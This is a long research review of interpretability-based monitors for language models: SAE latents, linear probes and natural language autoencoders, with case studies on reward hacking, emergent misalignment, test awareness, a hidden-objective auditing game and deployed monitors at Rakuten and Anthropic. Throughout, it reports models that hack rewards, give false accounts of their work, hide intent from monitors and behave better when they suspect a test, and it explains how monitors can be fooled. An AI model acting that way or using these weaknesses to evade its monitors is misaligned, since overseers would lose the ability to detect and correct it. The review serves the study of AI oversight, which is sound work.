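Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire describes its detectors as probes, not SAE monitors, so the work isn't evidence that SAE latents work as monitors. The company sells interpretability tools, including monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The claim that models "know" they are hacking is stronger than the claim that a signal accompanies hacking, because a model could represent that a task has a loophole whether or not it uses the loophole.

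Even an accurate probe may add little if the hack is already visible in the output. Suppose a faulty grader for arithmetic problems also accepts a wrong number that appears in the prompt, and the model learns to copy that number. A program can catch this without access to activations by comparing two strings. Hidden tests will likewise catch most code that only returns the answers to visible tests. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally, so a small model's hacks may well be this obvious. However, Rogero finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways.

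The argument for reading activations is stronger where the model's output is difficult to check. In its work on hallucinations, Goodfire gives the example of a claim about a historical figure's biography, which only an expert or a model with web search can check. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) makes a similar point about 10,000 lines of complex code, which no person could realistically review. A monitor can also stop an agent before it does something irreversible, which a check on the finished work cannot do.

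A separate language model can also give early warning by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI found that its models often stated their plans there, even writing "Let's hack". An activation monitor is therefore most useful when the reasoning doesn't mention the misconduct and the output is hard to check. Neither the F1 scores for Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor nor the comparison in *Beyond Liars' Bench* covers such cases separately.

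Checking a model's output can also produce wrong labels. When graders marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice at first suspected bugs in the graders, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. Comparing the account with the model's code exposed the account as false, because the numbers differed slightly. Someone who read only the account would have labelled those runs honest.

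### Latents that respond to wording

A latent that responds only to a phrase like "Let's hack" would look like an excellent detector of reward hacking until models stopped writing that phrase. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of mistake in latents that supposedly detect reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents whose activation differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text.

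The researchers then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent into the ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45–90% of the latents became more active, counting increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations and using whichever of several insertion methods had the strongest effect. One method also inserted the words that usually came before the token, and those words might contain a little reasoning. When only increases of at least 0.8 standard deviations counted, the share was still 23–66% in the 14 combinations the paper covers in most detail.

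Next, the researchers tested 248 of the latents that hadn't responded to inserted tokens. Gemini 3 Pro guessed which pattern each latent responded to, wrote ordinary text containing the pattern, and paraphrased reasoning to avoid it. A false alarm was ordinary text on which the latent reached at least half its highest value on the original reasoning, and a miss was a paraphrase on which it stayed below 5% of that value. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find examples of both. None of the 248 latents passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

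This is a very strict standard. Finding a few exceptions doesn't show how common they are, and a linear probe or an ordinary text classifier would probably fail the same search. A latent could therefore fail this test and still have good recall on ordinary traffic. The results do show that a large difference in a latent's activation between two collections of text is weak evidence for its label. Most studies of lying and reward hacking also start from two collections, which can differ in wording as well as conduct.

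Ma and colleagues also explain why an L1 penalty favours such cues. Suppose reasoning always includes a cue word, which adds strength 1 along one direction. The rest of the reasoning has about the same total strength, but it varies from text to text and is spread over 100 other directions, typically with about 0.1 on each. With the penalty from the earlier faint-signal calculation (λ = 0.4), the cue keeps 64% of its squared strength. The spread-out part keeps only about 1%, because nearly all its pieces are too weak to activate a latent, even though the dictionary has the right direction for each.

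This mechanism is separate from absorption and gives linear probes no clear advantage. In Ma and colleagues' model, the spread-out part averages zero along every direction, so a linear probe fitted to the raw activations would also rely mainly on the cue.

Researchers could apply the same two tests to a monitor for misconduct. They could insert words such as "cheat" and "grader" into transcripts of honest work and count the false alarms, then reword transcripts of real cheating and count the misses. Running a linear probe on the same transcripts would show whether latents depend more on wording than raw activations do.

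### What a probe reads and what the model uses

A signal might track the right concept and still have no effect on what the model does. Tiwari and colleagues tested this in their main experiment, using a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 while Gemma was instructed to answer incorrectly. They ranked the latents of a Gemma Scope SAE in two ways: by how closely each latent's decoder column aligned with the probe's direction, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in the latent. The top 100 latents in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

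The researchers then removed sets of 16 latents from the activation and recorded how many answers changed and how far the probe's score moved. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
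| Model most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The latents best aligned with the probe moved the probe's score three times as far as the latents that were high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. This supports the paper's warning that a latent can affect a probe without having much effect on the model.

The title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, still overstates the results. The researchers chose the first set in the table by how strongly each latent fires as well as its alignment, without using the model's answers. Removing that set changed nearly as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1%. Much of what the probe read in practice therefore affected the output. Tiwari and colleagues accept that the failure is specific to rankings that ignore how strongly latents fire.

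The experiment is also a limited test of deception. In the sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing the latents made the model more likely to answer "False" and didn't make it more honest.

The latents used to explain a linear probe can depend on how the probe was trained. Tiwari and colleagues fitted logistic regressions with different limits on the size of the weights, and all had a training accuracy of at least 98%. But only about 4 of the 30 latents most aligned with the probe under the tightest limit were also among the top 30 with no limit. A reviewer could therefore get almost entirely different explanations from two probes that classify equally well.

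### When a signal that isn't causal becomes dangerous

A monitor needs a signal that accompanies misconduct, but the signal doesn't have to cause it. For example, a latent that fires when the model reads its own test files might help catch attempts to tamper with them. Switching the latent off might not affect the tampering, but it would still be useful for monitoring as long as its activation correlated with tampering.

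The monitor's score can stop tracking misconduct in new situations, as when a model cheats on a task with no test files, or if developers train the model to avoid alarms. Such training can lower the score by reducing the misconduct or by changing only the signal the monitor reads. Tiwari and colleagues' results suggest the second is possible, since removing the latents best aligned with their probe changed its score considerably but left 94% of the answers unchanged.

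OpenAI saw a similar failure when it penalised signs of misconduct in the chain of thought. Most of the misconduct continued, and the models learned to hide their intent. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that models may be learning by accident to hide their misconduct from monitors used in training.

Some developers nevertheless want to use probes in training. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe to penalise cheating, and says this sharply reduced the models' tendency to cheat. The models were only about 1/300 the size of the leading ones, and larger models might find more ways to avoid a probe's penalty.

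In its work on hallucinations, Goodfire ran the probes on a frozen copy of the model, so training can't change how that copy represents a text. But the model being trained can still learn to write text that the probes misclassify.

A causal signal would be harder to remove without affecting the behaviour, but the monitor could still fail. Removing the whole direction of Tiwari and colleagues' probe left about 82% of the answers unchanged, so the model could usually reach the same answer without it. Developers who train against a probe can't assume that a lower score means less misconduct. In the puzzle experiment, they could check the file log. Without such a record, they would need a detector kept out of training and independently labelled cases to test it on.

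## Finding problems nobody has named in advance

The detectors compared so far all started from an already named concept, such as harmful intent or reward hacking. Training an SAE doesn't require a named concept, so SAEs might be better at finding unknown problems than at watching for known ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this difference reconciles the conflicting results on SAEs.

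### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues sort tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. Detection starts from a given concept, such as when someone asks whether a text mentions a basketball player, while discovery has to find the concept, such as when someone asks what the popular headlines have in common. "Unknown" here means only that the researcher can't say in advance which concept will answer the question, and the answer may be something as familiar as surprise.

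Movva and colleagues used an SAE to generate hypotheses about what predicts an outcome, such as a headline's popularity. They trained the SAE on vectors summarising whole texts, picked the latents that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe each one, with each description serving as a hypothesis. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and raters found them more helpful.

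Missed cases do less damage in discovery than in detection. Suppose 40% of popular headlines and 20% of the others mention protests, and a latent misses half of the mentions in each group. It fires on 20% of popular headlines and 10% of the others, so the researcher can still see that protests are linked to popularity. The researcher can then label the headlines for protests directly and stop using the latent. Peng and colleagues also argue that later checks can expose an unreliable latent in discovery, whereas in detection its errors directly affect the result.

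However, those checks can only reject false hypotheses. If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, or the latent stays at zero on the cases that matter, there is no hypothesis to check.

The distinction between detecting known concepts and discovering unnamed ones also only partly explains the negative results. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection scores partly to information lost in the SAE's reconstruction, but discovery suffers from the same loss. The difference is that few other methods can list candidates for an unnamed concept, whereas a probe or a prompt can detect a named one. This is a good reason to keep using SAEs for discovery even though probes are better at detection, but it doesn't explain why SAE probes lost more accuracy on unfamiliar data. Absorption and poor reconstruction are more plausible explanations for that.

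Peng and colleagues cite some positive results for SAEs on known concepts and don't claim that SAEs must fail there. Their argument is a reason to expect SAEs to help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. SAEs did help in a study at OpenAI but not in a later one at Anthropic.

### Latents for misaligned personas

Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers knew what the model did wrong but not what had changed inside it, so they compared its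 activations before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using some of the model's original training text.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen.
3. They took about 1,000 latents with large rises and added each one's decoder direction to the original model's activations. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting these directions made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.
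4. They read the texts on which those ten latents fired most strongly.

The latent with the strongest effect ranked tenth in step 2. It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or satire, including satirical bad advice. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, and that this character also behaves badly in other situations.

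The rise in the toxic persona latent separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The comparison is slightly circular, because the researchers had ranked the latents using nine of the misaligned models. However, they report that one such model was enough to find the most relevant latents. The result is based on each model's average over many answers, so it doesn't show that the latent could pick out individual harmful answers in ordinary traffic.

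The latent's activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. An alarm at 5% would therefore have correctly detected bad data, but it would have been too early to conclude that the models' behaviour was misaligned.

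Another model, trained to cheat on coding problems, also scored 0% on the misalignment test. Its toxic persona latent was more active than before, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. This is better evidence that the latent can reveal problems it wasn't chosen for, though it comes from a single case.

Unlike an ordinary investigator, the researchers already knew the behaviour, had prompts that produced it and could grade it automatically. When they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. A person could read 100 descriptions, but would have to recognise "sarcasm in fiction" as a warning sign without having seen the model misbehave.

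Ranking latents by average activation also favours changes that appear in many answers. If a latent rises by 5 on one answer in 10,000, its average rises by only 0.0005. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a prominent behaviour after brief, narrow fine-tuning, and that studying longer training might require other tools. They say SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods did. A linear probe might have separated the models equally well, but it wouldn't have led them to the explanation about personas.

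Arditi and Chen looked for similar latents in open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also adapts OpenAI's method, using a comparison that cancels out changes due only to the subject of the fine-tuning. For each subject, the researchers take the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most, then choose among them by hand, giving priority to descriptions that mention jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and other themes from the earlier work. This is a sensible way to find persona latents again, but it means the researchers partly decide in advance what to look for, and they could easily miss a latent whose description is unfamiliar or looks innocent.

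### Awareness of being tested

Anthropic has used similar comparisons before releasing models. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, includes a section on how internal representations changed during training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, some of the features Anthropic examined became active on e-mails designed to tempt the model into blackmail, and seemed to represent that the scenario was artificial.

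When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Good behaviour in a safety test may therefore depend partly on the model recognising the test, which matters even if nobody turns the features into a monitor.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used SAE latents to search training transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of that model's system card, says the SAE read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and had latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". According to *Section 4b*, from the same summary, an automated pipeline selected latents for concepts including reward hacking, deception and awareness of being tested. The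 pipeline flagged sampled transcripts on which these latents reached their 99th percentile, then grouped and filtered the results.

Here people had named the concepts but didn't know which transcripts would contain them or what form the misconduct would take. A percentile threshold always flags some transcripts, because some activations are always among the highest 1%. The number flagged is therefore a poor measure of how common misconduct is, and nobody reads a transcript on which all the chosen latents stay low.

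### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues designed a game that tests whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective. The model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic trained to be misaligned. Researchers first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to recommending doctors. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

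The auditor wins by finding the common cause of these habits, not just by listing them. In an earlier version with AI auditors, Bricken and colleagues found that an SAE could help the auditor win if the SAE's training data included the invented documents, but an SAE trained without them didn't help. The successful SAE may therefore have worked as an elaborate way of searching the training data for incriminating text.

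In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with an SAE trained only on general data. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers varied which tools it could use. The SAE didn't reliably help with any combination of tools. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none that clearly represented reward-model bias.

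Plain search worked well when the auditor could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. The auditor often searched for "reward model" or a similar term and found the documents almost immediately. The auditor did worse when it could search all the training data, because it seemed to assume that the fault came from later training and mostly searched that data.

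The game is only one case, but it weakens the argument that SAEs do best at discovery. An SAE can reveal a concept only if it learned a suitable latent during training. A developer who includes the right documents in the SAE's training data can also search those documents directly. But search depends on someone guessing a useful query, and it may fail when a harmful objective comes from combining many harmless documents.

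### Turning activations into text

The new tool in this version of the game was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses a written explanation where an SAE uses a list of latents. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a text z about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the squared error

‖h − AR(z)‖²

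where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Before this, both copies learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because early runs without that step sometimes degenerated into garbled text. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in the auditing game, an auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found NLA explanations that mentioned known reward-model biases. But when the auditor could search only the first-stage training data, the NLA gave no benefit over search alone.

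The comparison with SAEs is uneven because the two tools started with different information. The researchers built the NLA from a copy of the misaligned model, so it already had that model's knowledge of the invented study, while the SAE had to learn its latents from general text. This is still a practical advantage for the NLA, because a developer auditing a real model could use one in the same way.

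The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone facing an unfamiliar problem wouldn't know which layer to choose and would probably succeed less often.

Even the reported rate is low. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, ten attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time. But the auditor would still need to work out which of the ten reports was right, without an answer key.

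NLAs often invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across several tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. An NLA could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain, whereas an SAE latent's value comes from a fixed calculation on the activation, even if its label is misleading.

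The researchers therefore check NLA explanations with other methods, including SAE latents. In one case, a calculator was rigged to return 492, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, which supported this interpretation.

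NLAs also gave evidence that a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's transcripts and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, and in less than 1% of ordinary claude.ai conversations.

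Because one explanation out of 50 is enough to mark a transcript, the grader must rarely make mistakes. A false-positive rate of 0.1% per explanation would wrongly mark about 5% of transcripts if the errors were independent. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that the grader's real rate is much lower on them, though benchmark problems might confuse it more often. The measurement also rose and fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested. They recommend using the measurement to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

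Sampling can miss awareness too. If awareness were visible on 1% of a long answer's tokens, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 60% of the time. In the blackmail test, suspicion appeared in the model's output more often than the NLA detected it. Running the NLA on every token would reduce this problem, but it generates about 500 tokens per activation, so a 10,000-token transcript would need about 5 million tokens of explanation. The researchers consider this impractical for large-scale monitoring and say SAEs or linear probes might scale.

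### Faults in training data

A discovery is easier to check when the problem is in a dataset, because someone can look at the examples. In the harmful-intent study described earlier, Smith and colleagues noticed a fault in their data because of a latent for question marks. A detector could have used punctuation to guess whether a request was harmful.

Finding such a fault doesn't require an SAE. A classifier that counts words and punctuation marks would also give question marks a large weight, and anyone reading its largest weights would see them. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed the punctuation fault through a latent, then found that an ordinary linear probe could also expose it. An SAE is more useful when the pattern is hard to express as a word or symbol. Peng and colleagues describe a study of human preference data in which researchers used SAE latents to discover that people often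 preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability.

NLAs helped Anthropic find a problem of this harder kind. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had inferred from weak clues that the user's first language was not English. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. Once somebody suspected the training data, a search for Russian answers to English prompts could also have found some of these examples.

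### A catalogue of safety latents

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues latents before a particular problem appears. It labels 1,758 latents in Qwen2.5 3B related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. Describing every latent in many SAEs would cost too much, so the researchers first estimated which SAE would contain the most useful ones.

They used 10,000 pairs of texts, each made up of an original and a rewrite in which a language model had removed one concept and changed as little else as possible. One pair describes the same shooting game with "terrorist organizations" in the original and "enemy forces" in the rewrite. They counted the latents that fired on the original but not on the rewrite in more than 25% of pairs. The table shows results for TopK SAEs on the output of one layer's feed-forward part, before the model adds it to the residual stream.

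| k | Reconstruction error | Latents above 25% | Safety latents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error contained no latents that met the standard for safety, so a developer who chose it for its reconstruction would have had nothing to put in the catalogue. The quick count ranked these five SAEs correctly, partly because the researchers also used contrasting pairs to decide which latents counted as safety latents. The count was less accurate for an SAE on the residual stream, the usual place for a monitor. That SAE scored slightly below the k = 20 SAE in the table but contained more safety latents (505 compared with 366).

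The catalogue included only latents with precision above 0.75 and recall above 0.2 on the pairs. A latent could therefore qualify while missing almost 80% of a concept's examples. At the minimum values, it would also fire on about 6.7% of the rewritten texts. False alarms should be rarer on ordinary traffic, because the rewrites were written to resemble harmful texts, but these latents would still need separate testing before use as monitors.

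The researchers then checked the descriptions by simulation. They split each text into eight segments and had a language model predict from the description which segments would activate the latent. These scores correlated at 0.8 with scores from token-by-token predictions, and the method generated about 55% fewer tokens. People also labelled activations for 200 latents as a reference.

The descriptions predicted activations only modestly well. For the SAE with k = 200, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.29, so the predictions typically accounted for about 9% of the variance. Weng and colleagues treat a score above 0.2 as interpretable by people. That may be enough for exploring what a latent does, but it is a weak basis for trusting an alarm.

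Their examples include some misses. Three latents responded to the addresses of adult websites but barely fired on onlyfans.com, even though the model classed it as an adult site with high confidence. When a request about child sexual exploitation was in Hindi, several relevant latents fired weakly or not at all, and the model gave a harmful answer. The researchers think the model failed to understand the concept in Hindi. The dictionary might instead have had separate latents for Hindi, as with the "living room" latent described earlier, though that alone wouldn't explain the harmful answer.

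The catalogue covers only the four domains the researchers chose, and they list privacy leaks, self-replication and deceptive alignment as possible additions. It can reveal an unexpected kind of violent request, but the filter would probably remove a latent for a completely different danger before anyone described it.

### From a discovery to a monitor

A latent found by any of these methods gives a developer a hypothesis and a first set of examples. The developer can then train a linear probe on the raw activations for monitoring. Anthropic's work on awareness of being tested followed a similar path. The Sonnet 4.5 system card covers changes in the model's representations, experiments that inhibit the representations of being tested, and then probes for those representations.

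The developer shouldn't simply copy the latent's firings as labels, because the latent may have gaps. In the two-concept case described earlier, latent 1 fires on ordinary harmful requests, w₁, but not on requests about nerve agents, w₁ + w₂. Suppose the developer labels every text on which it fires as harmful and all other texts as harmless. If a share ε of the supposedly harmless texts are really about nerve agents, and the rest have activation 0, the difference in means is

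w = w₁ − ε(w₁ + w₂)

This probe gives nerve-agent requests a score of 1 − 2ε. If these requests make up one in 1,000 of the supposedly harmless texts, the score is 0.998, almost the same as for other harmful requests. The probe therefore detects the requests that the latent misses, even though every nerve-agent example was mislabeled as harmless.

Logistic regression may give a different result, because it fits the wrong labels more closely. The latent's encoder row, w₁ − w₂, separates those labels perfectly, so with enough mislabelled requests about nerve agents the probe could learn the same gap as the latent. The result for the difference in means also depends on the model representing both kinds of request along w₁, and Fomin's experiments suggest this is only partly true.

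The developer can look for such gaps by running a provisional probe over stored conversations and reading those that it scores highly but on which the latent does not activate. These include the probe's false alarms as well as the latent's misses, so someone has to label them before refitting the probe. A random sample of the remaining conversations would help find cases that both detectors missed, but for a rare harm it would have to be very large. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a missed case, the sample would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

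## Monitors in use

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, is the first company known to have put an SAE monitor into commercial use. It uses the monitor to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how the two companies built and tested it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since described larger monitoring systems, both of which start with a probe on the model's activations.

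### Personal data at Rakuten

The monitor has to find names, addresses, phone numbers and e-mail addresses in English and Japanese messages, so that Rakuten can filter them out before processing the messages further. It runs on every message, so it has to use little compute, and a missed address matters more than a false alarm. Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's traffic and couldn't train on customers' real data for privacy reasons, so it trained the monitor on messages written by language models.

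The main model's activations play no part. A smaller "sidecar" model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message alongside it:

1. The monitor cuts the message into chunks of up to 128 tokens, with an overlap of 32.
2. Llama processes each chunk, and the monitor takes the residual stream after layer 12, which has 4,096 numbers per token.
3. An SAE trained on English and Japanese web text turns these into 32,768 latents, most of them zero.
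4. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, assigns each token to one of the four kinds of personal data or to none.

Goodfire compared this SAE probe with activation probes, which read the raw activations, and with attention probes. It also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to do the whole task. The first of three test sets came from the same synthetic source as the training data. The second added synthetic messages made to resemble real ones. The third was real traffic, which varied more in format and length and had a different mix of personal data.

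The main measure was recall, counted over whole items such as a full address. The monitor gets an exact match if it marks exactly the right tokens, and a partial match if it marks at least half of them as personal data of any kind. Marking nine of an address's ten tokens, for example, counts only as a partial match.

| Compared with | Result for the SAE probe |
|---|---|
| Activation probes | Higher recall, and a much smaller loss on real traffic |
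| Attention probes | Higher recall, and a smaller loss on real traffic |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa, exact match | About equal |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa, partial match | Worse |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | F1 of 96%, compared with 51% |
| GPT-5 Mini, asked directly | Comparable accuracy at a tenth of the cost |
| Claude Opus 4.1, asked directly | Comparable accuracy at 1/500 of the cost |

The partial-match result means DeBERTa less often left most of an item unmarked, which is the more serious error for a filter. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is better in some settings, but it argues that once a sidecar is running, a developer can add another probe with almost no extra resources and without disturbing the existing ones. That's a good argument for a company with dozens of things to detect, but it also applies to probes on raw activations.

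The last three rows of the table also provide little evidence about SAEs in particular. The saving comes from using a small model, and Goodfire points out that activation probes offer the same saving. The 96% score came from a classifier trained on labelled examples, while the 51% score came from a model that received only a prompt. The sidecar appears to have been the base version of Llama, which Meta hadn't trained to follow instructions. If the judge was the same version, its low score isn't surprising.

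### Why latents helped on this task

In SAEs' favour, their probes lost less accuracy on real traffic. This finding contradicts most earlier comparisons, including DeepMind's. It surprised Goodfire, which suggests several explanations.

One possible explanation for the SAE probe's advantage is that Goodfire's SAE had only 8 latents for each dimension of the activation, while most earlier SAEs had about 32. A smaller dictionary should split concepts less, which would help a probe with few training examples. The other evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size hardly mattered, though their smallest dictionaries had fewer than 5 latents per dimension. In a separate test on Japanese alone, Goodfire used an SAE with 32 latents per dimension, and the SAE probe still beat the activation probe, though only on familiar data.

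Goodfire also suggests that the shift from synthetic to real messages was larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Size alone seems an unlikely explanation, because SAE probes lost more performance than linear probes in those studies, and a larger shift might have widened that gap. The kind of shift may matter more. A phone number is still a phone number when the message around it has a different length or layout. Similarly, the translated prompts in the biology study by Bricken and colleagues kept their content when the language changed, and latents also did better there.

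The labels also differed. Goodfire classified individual tokens, and a latent that fires on phone numbers is already close to what such a monitor has to detect, whereas harmful intent depends on the whole request. But TopicScope also labels individual tokens, and latents did only about as well as raw activations on it.

Language probably affected the results. On familiar data, SAE probes did better than activation probes on Japanese and on the two languages together, but not on English alone. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support Japanese. The SAE was trained on a large amount of ordinary Japanese text, while the activation probes were trained only on the synthetic messages, so the SAE may have supplied patterns that those messages lacked. This would be an advantage of training without labels. However, the Japanese test also used a different version of Llama and a different SAE design,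 which could explain some of the difference.

The choice of classifier could also explain some of the gap. A decision tree tests one value at a time, for example whether value 812 is above 0.3. This works well for latents, which often have a meaning of their own, but poorly for raw activations, where a concept's direction usually runs across thousands of coordinates. Goodfire's main activation probe used XGBoost and a second one used a random forest, both of which are built on decision trees. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and kept whichever classifier did best for each input, but didn't say which data it used to decide. If it used synthetic data, it may have rejected a linear probe that would have performed better on real traffic.

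The attention probes partly test this, because they can combine all the coordinates. On real traffic, they did better than the activation probes but worse than the SAE probe, so the classifier is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The same doubt applies to Goodfire's experiments with wrong labels, because nearly all the probes in them used random forests. Goodfire changed the labels of 1% to 50% of the training data, for example by marking part of a name as a phone number. SAE probes generally did better at every level, even on English alone, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had found no average gain from latents when labels were wrong.

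Goodfire sells interpretability tools and ran the test itself, with co-authors from Rakuten. In its favour, it reports that DeBERTa did as well or better, and that it tried many settings and several variants of the attention probes. It also had little chance to tune its methods to traffic it couldn't see. Still, nobody outside the two companies can repeat the test on the real messages, and Goodfire reports the monitor's accuracy before deployment but not how much personal data it has missed since.

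A developer who can label some real traffic may not need an SAE. In *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, adding 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the probes' average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97. Those probes detected high-stakes interactions, so the gains may not carry over to detecting personal data. But labelling a few hundred messages would be easy to try before training an SAE, unless privacy rules forbid it.

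### What reading the latents costs

Rakuten's monitor takes about 134 million multiplications per token to compute all its latents, because it multiplies 4,096 numbers by each of 32,768 encoder rows. A forward pass through Llama 3.1 8B takes roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, or one for each parameter.

| Computation for one token | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Linear probe for one concept | 4,096 |
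| Ten selected latents | 40,960 |
| All 32,768 latents | 134 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B as far as layer 12 | About 2.7 billion |
| All of Llama 3.1 8B | About 8 billion |

The full set of latents therefore adds less than 2% to the compute needed to run the sidecar. The monitor doesn't need the later layers, so a developer could stop Llama after layer 12, and the latents would then add about 5%. In either case, replacing the SAE with a linear probe would save very little compute.

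When a monitor instead reads the main model's own activations, which the model has to compute anyway, the encoder does most of the monitor's computation. It needs 32,768 times as much computation as a linear probe for one concept, but for an 8-billion-parameter model this is still under 2% of a forward pass. The encoder's weights also take up about 270 megabytes of memory at two bytes each.

Using only a few latents avoids most of this computation, but only in some designs. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a monitor that uses ten latents can skip the other 32,758, but with TopK it has to compute them all to rank them. BatchTopK normally switches to fixed thresholds after training, which would let a monitor compute only the latents it uses. But Goodfire used a version that keeps ranking the latents across a whole sequence of tokens, so Rakuten's monitor needs the full encoder.

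Ranking across a sequence also lets a strong latent on a later token displace a weaker one on an earlier token, so no value is final until the monitor has read the whole chunk. This isn't a problem when a user's message arrives complete, but a monitor that has to stop a reply halfway through would need fixed thresholds.

### Anthropic's probe cascade

Anthropic's monitor is meant to block jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it has to stop replies halfway through. In early work on reducing the computation needed for monitoring, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026)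 developed this approach into a two-stage system for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned for the task. The final score combines the two:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

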